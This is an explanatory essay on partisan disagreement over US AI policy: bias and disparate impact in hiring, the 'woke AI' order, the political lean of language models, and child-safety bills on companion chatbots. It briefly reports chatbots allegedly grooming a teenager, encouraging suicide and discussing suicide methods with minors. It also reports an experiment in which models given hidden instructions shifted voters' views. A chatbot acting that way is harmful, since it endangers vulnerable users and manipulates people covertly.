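Voters on the left and right may mean different things by the goals they share. "Protecting workers" could mean collective bargaining, a family wage, reserving some jobs for humans or a cheque funded by AI profits. Pollsters could find out whether the two sides want different things by asking people to choose between these policies, or between child protection and free speech when the two conflict. Most of the existing questions that force a choice set safety against speed, which distinguishes AI's critics from its promoters but doesn't show where the critics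 disagree with each other.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) provides some evidence on more contested values. It surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024 about how AI systems should behave. Respondents rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). These are the average ratings.

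| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias to ensure fairness between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Support for an AI feature falls as its purpose becomes more openly moral. Nearly everyone wants AI to give accurate answers, but people are more cautious about AI that promotes a vision of the good society. Still, American support for reducing bias was almost as strong as support for preventing harm. Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four of these features higher than other people did.

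The wording probably made bias look less divisive than it is. The question mentioned "fairness and equity" but didn't say which answers count as biased, and that is what left and right disagree about when they argue over the politics of chatbots. "Positive societal values" is even vaguer, because respondents could each have different values in mind. The survey also asked what people look for in a service they choose for themselves, and someone may prefer a chatbot that avoids bias without wanting a law that requires all chatbots to avoid it.

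### Moral foundations theory

Psychologists often explain political disagreement with moral foundations theory. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, who developed it, argue that moral judgments draw on several basic concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their American surveys, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five more equal weight. The theory seems to fit the AI debate well, since complaints about biased hiring software appeal to fairness and Bannon's charge that transhumanism is blasphemy appeals to sanctity. But the surveys of AI opinion discussed here did not measure people's moral foundations, so they do not show that the foundations predict what voters want from AI law.

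Voters' views on AI may not follow the expected left-right divide. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch started from the idea that conservatives tend to prioritize order and safety while liberals care more about equity. They found that people on the left attached more importance to reducing bias, as expected, but also to preventing harmful content. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that the main other influences on attitudes to AI were experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, gender, and whether people thought innovators should have to prove a technology safe before proceeding.

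The recent reversal between the parties is also hard to explain by moral foundations alone. Palm and colleagues cite a 2021 study that linked conservatism to distrust of AI, and Pew's surveys found Republicans more worried than Democrats for several years. By summer 2026, Democrats were more worried. Deep moral outlooks are unlikely to have changed that fast, so events and party loyalties probably explain more of the shift. Moral foundations could still affect which uses of AI people object to. For example, a conservative may be relaxed about the pace of AI but appalled by an AI sexual companion, which a survey question about pace would not detect.

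## Why do left and right disagree about what makes AI biased?

Americans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey wanted AI to be less biased, but left and right often mean different things by "biased". Suppose an employer uses AI to score job applicants and hires everyone who scores at least 70. A hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The employer hires 60 from group A and 30 from group B.

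Two kinds of discrimination under American law could apply here. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex, religion or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. This employer applies the same cut-off to everyone, so there is no disparate treatment. But group B's selection rate is half of group A's. Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, officials generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

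The employer could raise the ratio to 0.8, and still fill the same 90 jobs, by using a different cut-off for each group.

| Cut-off | Hired from A | Hired from B | Ratio | Applicant who scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | Hired from either group |
| 73 for A, 67 for B | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | Hired only from group B |

Left-leaning critics tend to see the ratio of 0.5 as unfair, while conservatives tend to think it unfair to reject someone from group A who has the same score as someone from group B who is hired. With these scores and 90 jobs to fill, the employer cannot satisfy both.

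Congress banned separate cut-offs for race, sex, religion and national origin in 1991. The dispute now is over whether the law should push the employer to change the scoring system for everyone. The Supreme Court said it should in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded black workers more often than white workers, though neither had much to do with how well people did the job.

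A ratio of 0.5 does not prove that the employer broke the law. A worker who sues must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The two sides may also disagree about what the scores measure. If the system learned from managers who had underrated group B, a member of that group who scores 67 may do the job as well as a member of group A who scores 73. Correcting the scores would then make them more accurate, but it would make them less accurate if they already predict performance equally well for both groups. Employers can test this by comparing scores with later performance, but only for the people they hired, and prejudiced managers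 may be judging that performance.

### The case against disparate impact

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the conservative position in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). Title VII is the main federal law against job discrimination. The opinion holds that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal outcomes. It adds that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race to keep outcomes even across groups.

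Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White firefighters did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. The case shows that employers do face this pressure, but also that the law already punished an employer for giving in to it too easily.

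The opinion rejects separate cut-offs, and it also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, an employer who replaces the scoring system because too few members of group B pass may wrong group A, even though the new system applies to everyone on the same terms. Better data would not end this disagreement, because it is no longer about whether the scores are accurate.

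The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, gave up disparate-impact claims altogether in August 2026. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* adds the moral objection that such claims carry the weight of an accusation of racism without requiring evidence of a racist motive.

Defenders of disparate impact answer that motive is the wrong test for software. Free Press, a left-leaning media advocacy group, says in its statement *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most models are not designed to discriminate and simply reflect people's inputs and design choices. The FTC replies that judges are good at seeing through neutral excuses. That skill helps when an employer is hiding a discriminatory motive, but an employer who buys a scoring system may not have one. The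 system could mark people down for their postcode or a career gap, which can stand in for race or sex without anyone noticing.

Right-leaning critics have their own reason to be wary of abandoning the doctrine, because it also covers religion. A system that favors applicants who can work on Saturdays would reject many observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists, even if its designers didn't intend that.

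The Justice Department's opinion would leave workers a much narrower claim, because an employer would need only a rational business purpose for a practice and a worker would need stronger proof of what caused the gap. However, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes that the opinion does not change Title VII or earlier court rulings, so workers can still bring their own suits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review reported that the government's agenda listed November 2026 as the projected date for a final decision.

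### Colorado's retreat

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and its legislators applied the disparate-impact idea to AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of traits such as age, colour or disability. It gave companies a duty to prevent such discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. According to the law firm Proskauer, employers' obligations would have included risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews.

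Because the definition included impact, an employer could not defend a system merely by showing that it ignored race. The law also exempted efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Supporters thought this exception was sensible, but opponents thought it permitted the discrimination the law was supposed to ban.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but invited legislators to revise it. They could not agree on how, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint on April 24. The department argued that the law forced companies to speak and made them take race and sex into account, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*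 (2026). Three days after the department's complaint, a judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of the state's attorney general.

On May 14 Polis signed a replacement law that removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Employers that let automated tools materially influence their decisions will instead have to notify people, keep records and offer human review. A rejected applicant from group B could ask a person to look again, but the new law does not require the employer to check whether the system rejects group B more often. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that many companies are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

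The legal site LexBlog attributes the substance of Colorado's rewrite mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says that federal pressure mostly affected its speed. The change therefore does not show that Colorado's politicians adopted the conservative view of discrimination. The new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suit was still pending in October and that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

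### The federal order against "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is about bias in what language models write, whereas Colorado's law was about bias in decisions. One of the order's examples of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google's Gemini produced such pictures in 2024, after the company adjusted it to show a range of people.

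Like the complaint against separate cut-offs, this one objects that the company altered an accurate result to change how groups were represented. The objection is convincing for pictures of George Washington, but there is no single accurate picture of "a doctor", and a model that draws only white men when asked for one misrepresents the profession.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

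In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Agencies must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. They had until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies may sell a different model to other customers. Many will find it cheaper, though, to build one model that satisfies the government.

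In July 2026 the FTC proposed going further and sought comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to an FTC press release (2026), a company that distorts its system's output for an undisclosed ideological purpose could be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. In the proposal, the FTC names Colorado's law as a possible cause of such distortion. The trade publication PPC Land reports the FTC's reasoning that a ban on algorithmic discrimination pushes developers to alter accurate outputs until the results for different groups are equal.

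The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The hiring example suggests that neither side can be right about every system, because a correction may improve one set of scores and make another less accurate. The FTC's argument is also less relevant in Colorado now that the state has dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, and even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself.

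### Do AI models lean left?

The order assumes that somebody can tell when a model is partisan. Researchers have mostly tested for this by giving models political questionnaires written for people. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Other researchers compared GPT-4's usual answers with those it gave when asked to respond as supporters of different parties. Its usual answers were closer to the ones it gave as a Democrat in the United States, a Labour supporter in Britain and a supporter of President Lula in Brazil.

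Hagendorff (2025) reviews this research in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* and concludes that models do lean left, though he thinks many of the studies used poor methods. A multiple-choice test forces a model to pick an answer it might not give in an ordinary conversation, and small changes in wording can reverse the result. The lean also varies by topic.

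In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid having to define a neutral centre by comparing models with real people. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large survey of voters. They then placed the models on the same scales as 1,327 legislators, 16 justices and the voters.

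The models varied widely overall, and many looked moderate only because their strong positions on different subjects cancelled out. A model might be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another, as moderate voters often are. A procurement officer who checked only a model's average score could therefore approve one that is strongly left-wing on immigration and strongly right-wing on taxes.

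The researchers had told each model to pretend to be a voter, judge or member of Congress, which is not how most people use a chatbot, but they got broadly similar results without those instructions. Their scales only measure a model's position relative to Americans, so they cannot show what that position ought to be.

In a separate experiment, the same team had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instruction, which had no detectable effect. A hidden instruction may therefore influence voters more than a model's usual lean, though the experiment did not test the effect of years of daily use.

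### Does training for honesty and harmlessness cause the lean?

Companies commonly train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that the last two goals make a left-wing lean inevitable. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are mainly concerns of the left. Honesty means following the best evidence, and therefore contradicting people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, who he says are more common on the far right. He cites research in which training models to be more truthful also moved them to the left. Studies also suggest that the lean appears mostly when models are trained for these goals, rather than earlier, when they first learn from a mass of text.

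The argument about honesty is strong where the dispute is about facts. A company should not train its model to cast doubt on vaccines to please one party. But most political questions also involve values, and climate evidence cannot settle how much voters should pay for petrol. The evidence does not always favour the left, either. Most economists are sceptical of rent control.

Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness is weaker, because it depends on what companies count as harm. He notes that their guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which moral foundations theory associates with conservatives, but a company could add them. Hawley and Toscano would say that a chatbot that offers a lonely teenager sexual companionship is doing harm, and a company that agreed would train its model to refuse. So the lean follows from the idea of harm that companies chose, and they could choose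 another without giving up on harmlessness.

Hagendorff also claims that left-leaning governments tend to produce better results, such as lower inequality and longer lives. These are correlations, and places with different governments also differ in wealth and many other ways. A conservative who cares most about marriage rates or religious freedom would also judge governments by different results.

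### Can anyone define neutrality without taking a side?

Hagendorff thinks neutrality is neither possible nor desirable, because it would mean indifference to harm. Aldahoul and colleagues argue more modestly that political neutrality has no clear definition, so neither does a departure from it.

The simplest definition of political neutrality is the midpoint between the parties, but that point moves whenever a party does, and in Washington it would be well to the right of where it is in Stockholm. A model would also have to take a middle position on questions of fact. A model that matched public opinion instead would get facts wrong whenever the public did.

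A better test is to give a model matching requests from each side, such as a speech for a gun rights group and one for a gun control group, and see whether it helps equally well. A company can measure the result without defining a political midpoint, and the test can catch a lot of favouritism. But it can't settle which requests match. Conservatives might pair a joke about Christians with one about Muslims, while some on the left would say that a joke about a minority does more damage.

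Trump's order takes a side by naming DEI as a dogma and giving no example from the right. Its definition of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists consider findings. A model that accurately described the evidence for them might satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle, but a vendor's lawyers might still worry that it didn't comply with the order.

A chatbot can stay neutral more easily than a system that makes decisions. If a user asks whether the employer in the example discriminated, the chatbot can explain both meanings of "discrimination" and leave the user to judge. The hiring system has to use some cut-off, and every cut-off favours one of the two views.

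### Disclosure

If nobody can agree on what neutral means, the law could instead require companies to disclose the principles they train their models to follow. People on both sides have asked for something like this. The "woke AI" order lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's specification, its evaluations or its system prompt (the instructions a company gives the model before each conversation). The AFL-CIO wants plain explanations for workers, and Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to make transparency a priority. Some companies already publish their specifications.

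Under the FTC's proposal, a company may avoid a charge of deception by being truthful about its model's aims, according to Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the disclosure must be more prominent the further a model departs from what users would expect. Officials would therefore have to decide what an ordinary user expects, which would reopen the argument over neutrality. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the proposal would make the agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the disclaimers would worsen the violation of free speech.

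A rule requiring the same documents from every company would avoid most of this problem, because no official would have to decide which models are biased. A conservative could check the documents for progressive assumptions, and a civil rights group could check whether a company had stopped testing for discrimination. Such a rule might still fail in court. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's disclosure requirements were compelled speech, and Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's labels. The government has more freedom to set terms when it is the customer, so the rule would be safer in a contract than in a statute.

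Published principles also show only how a company intends its model to behave. The model may not follow them, so outsiders would need to test it as well. Disclosure also helps a chatbot's customers more than job applicants, because applicants can't switch to a different system. Telling the applicants in groups A and B exactly how the system scored them would help them complain, but a legislature or court would still have to decide whose complaint is right.

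## Why does agreement on protecting children break down over the details?

Disclosure protects children even less than it protects job applicants, since few children will read a company's specification before confiding in its chatbot. Critics on the left and right want stronger protection for children, and agree on this more widely than on almost anything else in AI policy.

Much of the agreement comes from the deaths of a few teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after spending hours a day with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She later told Congress that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, and that the one he told about his suicidal thoughts never suggested talking to a person, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety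 stalls in Florida House* (2026). Adam Raine, 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents say it discussed suicide methods with him, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and killed herself within a year.

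These cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, because some of the many teenagers who use chatbots would have been in danger anyway. But legislators don't need to know how often this happens to conclude that a product should not encourage a child to die.

They worry most about companion chatbots, which play a lasting character and act as a friend, lover or therapist. A child may grow attached to a companion that is always available and affectionate, and the company that owns it has a commercial reason to prolong the attachment. In the Senate, Josh Hawley said that no profit could justify destroying families. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, supported the same bill as Hawley but argued that technology companies cannot be relied on to follow their consciences. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal.

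### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal had already spent years on a similar alliance. In 2022 he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about social media. Its main provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

In a video published in 2023 by Family Policy Alliance, a conservative group, Blackburn said that conservatives' priorities should include "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture", according to NBC News' *Senator appeared to suggest bipartisan bill would censor transgender content online*. She also said that children were being "indoctrinated", PinkNews reported in *‘Kids Online Safety Act’ will ‘protect’ children from trans content* (2023). Her office replied that critics had taken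 her words out of context and that the bill was not meant to target or censor any group. Her Democratic co-sponsor also denied that the bill would do this, according to the headline of AlterNet's *GOP senator says her bill will shield minors from 'the transgender'*.

LGBTQ and civil liberties groups had warned of this use of the bill before the video appeared. Transgender teenagers have high rates of anxiety and depression, so an official could claim that material about gender identity causes these conditions. A platform that feared a lawsuit might then remove the material, including advice that helps these teenagers. Blackburn's remark gave opponents a reason to ask who would interpret the bill, though it does not prove that the bill would lead to such removals.

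The sponsors responded in February 2024 by tying the duty of care more closely to design features, such as endless scrolling, and leaving its enforcement to the FTC instead of state attorneys general. Several national LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, then dropped their opposition, but the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF remained opposed.

The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 that July, but the House never voted on it. The three opponents were Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul and Mike Lee, both Republicans. Wyden feared that a future administration would use the law to suppress information for gay and transgender teenagers, while Paul warned that it would silence a wide range of speech.

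The two chambers were still divided in 2026. In June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. It replaces the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal called the House version of KOSA "dead in the Senate". In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version that keeps the duty. The committee's package would also make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026).

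### Four answers to companion chatbots

The main AI proposals have had similarly lopsided votes. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 the following April, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. By May it had 20 sponsors, seven of them Republicans. Florida's senate twice passed an "AI Bill of Rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican. The New York and California legislatures went further and sent bills on AI companions to their governors.

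| Proposal | Main rule for minors | Enforcer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal) | No AI companions for anyone under 18 | US attorney general, with a smaller role for the states | Out of committee since April 30, awaiting a vote in the full Senate |
| Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Companion accounts only with a parent's consent | State Department of Legal Affairs | Passed the state senate 35–2 and 37–1, died in the House both times |
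| New York S 9051 | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18 | State attorney general | Passed the legislature in June, signature not confirmed |
| California SB 243 | Reminders, breaks and limits on sexual content | Injured users, through private lawsuits | In force since January 1 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in October 2025. It lets minors use companion chatbots but requires operators to remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a person. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age, such as referring them to a crisis line. New York's bill is much stricter, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

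Florida's bill failed for reasons that had little to do with children. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican like DeSantis, said the federal government should handle AI, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). This was also the White House's position. News From The States adds that the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas. DeSantis called a special session in April, and the bill died in a House subcommittee the day after the Senate passed it, BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026) shows.

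### What counts as harm?

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that they want to self-harm, and also that they feel transgender and are afraid to tell their parents. Left and right would agree that the chatbot should not encourage self-harm and should direct the teenager to someone who can help.

Even here the wording matters. The original GUARD Act made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide. The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), covers only a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors. Under the narrower wording, companies are less likely to block every conversation about suicide, including helpful ones, but prosecutors may find the law harder to apply. For example, the chatbot in Setzer's last conversation told him to "come home", and a defence lawyer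 could argue that this did not solicit suicide.

Both sides also want to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, but they disagree about what is sexual. The original bill covered chatbots that risked encouraging a minor to "describe" sexually explicit conduct, wording that might have covered a child's report of abuse. The committee limited the offence mostly to erotic material, so a factual answer about contraception is now much less likely to be an offence.

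The second part of the teenager's message is harder to agree on. None of the four proposals defines talk about gender identity as a harm, but a duty to prevent anxiety and depression, like KOSA's, could still revive the dispute. A conservative official could argue that a chatbot worsened the teenager's distress by affirming a transgender identity, while a progressive official could say the same of a chatbot that refused to discuss it. Research could show which response usually helps, but it would not settle whether parents have a right to know.

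The House avoided much of this problem by listing harms that are mostly crimes already, but its list leaves out the gradual emotional dependence that many parents complain about. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tries to cover it (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Left and right can both oppose "unhealthy emotional dependence", but a regulator would still need to define when an attachment becomes unhealthy.

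### Age checks and anonymity

To keep minors away from a product, a company has to find out which of its users are adults. The GUARD Act would make companies freeze every existing companion account until they verified that its owner was an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies could check an identity document, use age information from a bank, app store or phone account that was based on such a document, or use any other commercially reasonable method.

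No method of checking age is perfect. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its check is wrong about 5% of each age group. It would admit 5,000 minors and turn away 45,000 adults, who would have to prove their age another way. A stricter check would catch more minors but also turn away more adults, and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would give the company good reason to be strict.

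In its response to the amended bill, EFF objects that many Americans lack current identity documents or accounts at major banks, and that others will stop using a service rather than identify themselves. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, keep it no longer than necessary and never sell it. These limits reduce the privacy risk, but thieves can steal data while a company holds it. A person who wants to discuss an illness or an abusive marriage anonymously may not find these protections sufficient.

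A law can also lead to age checks without requiring them. The KIDS Act protects users whom a platform knows to be minors. EFF's Joe Mullin expects platforms to collect proof of age anyway, in case a court later decides they should have known a user was a minor.

This dispute does not follow party lines. Gage reports that Fairplay and Encode, two child-safety campaign groups, want mandatory age checks, while EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology see the checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet. The Center signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a free-market conservative group, so the opponents have their own alliance of left and right.

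### Parents, companies and testers

Concern for families can support either banning AI companions for minors or letting parents choose. The GUARD Act bans them even when parents approve. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child, which many conservatives would regard as a decision for the family. But Toscano and his co-authors argued in their statement on family policy that parents often cannot resist technology alone.

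Florida's bill was closer to the second view. It would have given parents the right to control their children's interactions with chatbots, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). This would help most families, but the 15-year-old in the example would need permission from the people they are afraid to tell. Civil libertarians may object even to a family account. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes another federal bill for the reason in his title. Before passing the KIDS Act, the House removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent.

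A duty of care puts the burden on the company, so it protects children whose parents are absent or careless. It can also cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who criticized the House's weaker standard, said that companies were seeking to avoid any duty to design their products safely. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objects that the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the places people use to speak. Companies also cannot easily know in advance what would satisfy a broad duty, so they may block anything controversial to be safe.

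Left and right could both support testing how chatbots handle self-harm. A tester could hold hundreds of simulated conversations in the role of a distressed teenager and count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to suggest help. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for such tests before release, but the GUARD Act doesn't require them. If officials also tested how the chatbot responds to the teenager's feelings about gender, they would have to decide which answer passes, and the two sides could disagree about that.

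### Who would enforce the law?

Some people on the left object to child-safety laws mainly because conservative officials would enforce them. The journalist behind Spitfire News made this argument after attending a Manhattan meeting held by Humans First. The group opposes the AI industry and has organizers from both left and right, including Joe Allen, the former *War Room* editor. Nearly everyone in the mostly liberal audience indicated concern about mass surveillance, yet the group was supporting Florida's bill, which would probably have required age checks. The article argues that Democrats vote for such laws but rarely get a say in how officials enforce them. Trump's administration would enforce the federal laws, and politicians like DeSantis could enforce the state ones.

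The history of KOSA supports this objection. In 2024 its sponsors reassured LGBTQ groups by having the FTC enforce the bill's duty of care. The following year, under Trump's appointees, the FTC held a workshop on what it called the dangers of "gender-affirming care" for minors, and it no longer looked safer than a conservative state attorney general. If the GUARD Act became law in January 2027, it would take effect 180 days later, and Trump's attorney general would enforce it for about a year and a half.

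Conservatives have the same problem in reverse, since New York's bill would put Letitia James, a Democratic attorney general whom many of them distrust, in charge of its fines. Every law carries some risk of partisan enforcement, so the objection is a reason to leave officials less to decide, not to reject all child protection. The committee's version of the GUARD Act does some of this by barring the US attorney general from creating requirements that the act doesn't expressly authorize, and by letting state attorneys general seek court orders but not fines.

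Private lawsuits do not rely on officials to act. Garcia sued under existing law without waiting for a prosecutor, and California's statute lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. Because plaintiffs must have been injured, activists who merely dislike a chatbot's opinions should find it hard to sue. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and many families cannot afford one. The GUARD Act does not provide for private suits.

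States also want to keep their own powers. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that 44 attorneys general from both parties warned that the KIDS Act could limit their enforcement of stronger laws. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted against it. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, replied that the act was "a floor, not the ceiling".

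### Rules on design and rules on content

The provisions that have kept bipartisan support are mostly narrow. The GUARD Act, the KIDS Act and California's law all require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Bans on sexual exchanges with minors and on encouraging self-harm also recur. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, included rules against encouraging self-harm and romantic interaction in their July bill, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Support has been less stable for broad age checks, mandatory parental consent and the duty of care. For example, the GUARD Act's sponsors first wanted age checks for nearly all chatbots but later limited them to companion chatbots.

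Rules on product design probably win support from both parties more easily because officials can apply them without judging opinions. A reminder every three hours interrupts a conversation about gender, the Bible or football in the same way. A hostile official can do less damage with such a rule, so each party has less reason to fear the other's return to power. Mike Lee voted against KOSA in 2024 but later became a sponsor of the GUARD Act. One senator's record is weak evidence, but it fits this explanation.

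Industry also prefers narrow rules, for its own reasons. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, tools for parents and targeted safeguards, and opposes age checks, content restrictions and bans. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. She also warns that the nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states could create a confusing patchwork of laws. Both parties support some of her preferred safeguards, but companies can narrow a law until it no longer covers their own products. McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, have sought exemptions for some of their key products while helping to write state chatbot laws. Children can come to confide in a homework assistant, so a rule that depends on how a company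 markets its product would be easy to evade.

The distinction between design and content is also less clear for chatbots than for social media. A platform can turn off endless scrolling without changing any post, but a companion chatbot's design consists largely of its responses. The GUARD Act defines a companion partly by "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment", so someone has to read the chatbot's responses to know whether the law applies. EFF worries that the definition could cover a customer service chatbot that responds sympathetically to an angry customer.

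Courts have not settled whether such rules restrict speech. In Garcia's case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, which let most of her claims proceed. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling helps legislators who want to keep sexual chatbots from minors, but it gives much less support to a ban on affectionate ones, because the Court relied on states' long-recognized power to keep sexual material from children.

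## Can people agree on a rule for different reasons?

Josh Hawley supports the GUARD Act to protect families, and Richard Blumenthal supports it because he doesn't trust technology companies. Political theorists have three main accounts of agreements like this one, which differ on how much the parties must have in common and what would end their agreement.

### Consensus and truce

John Rawls asked how a democracy can last when its citizens permanently disagree about religion and what makes life worth living. He thought free institutions naturally produce such disagreement and that a government could end it only by oppression. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that citizens can still share a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions that does not rest on any one religion or philosophy. These principles include basic rights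 and fair opportunities.

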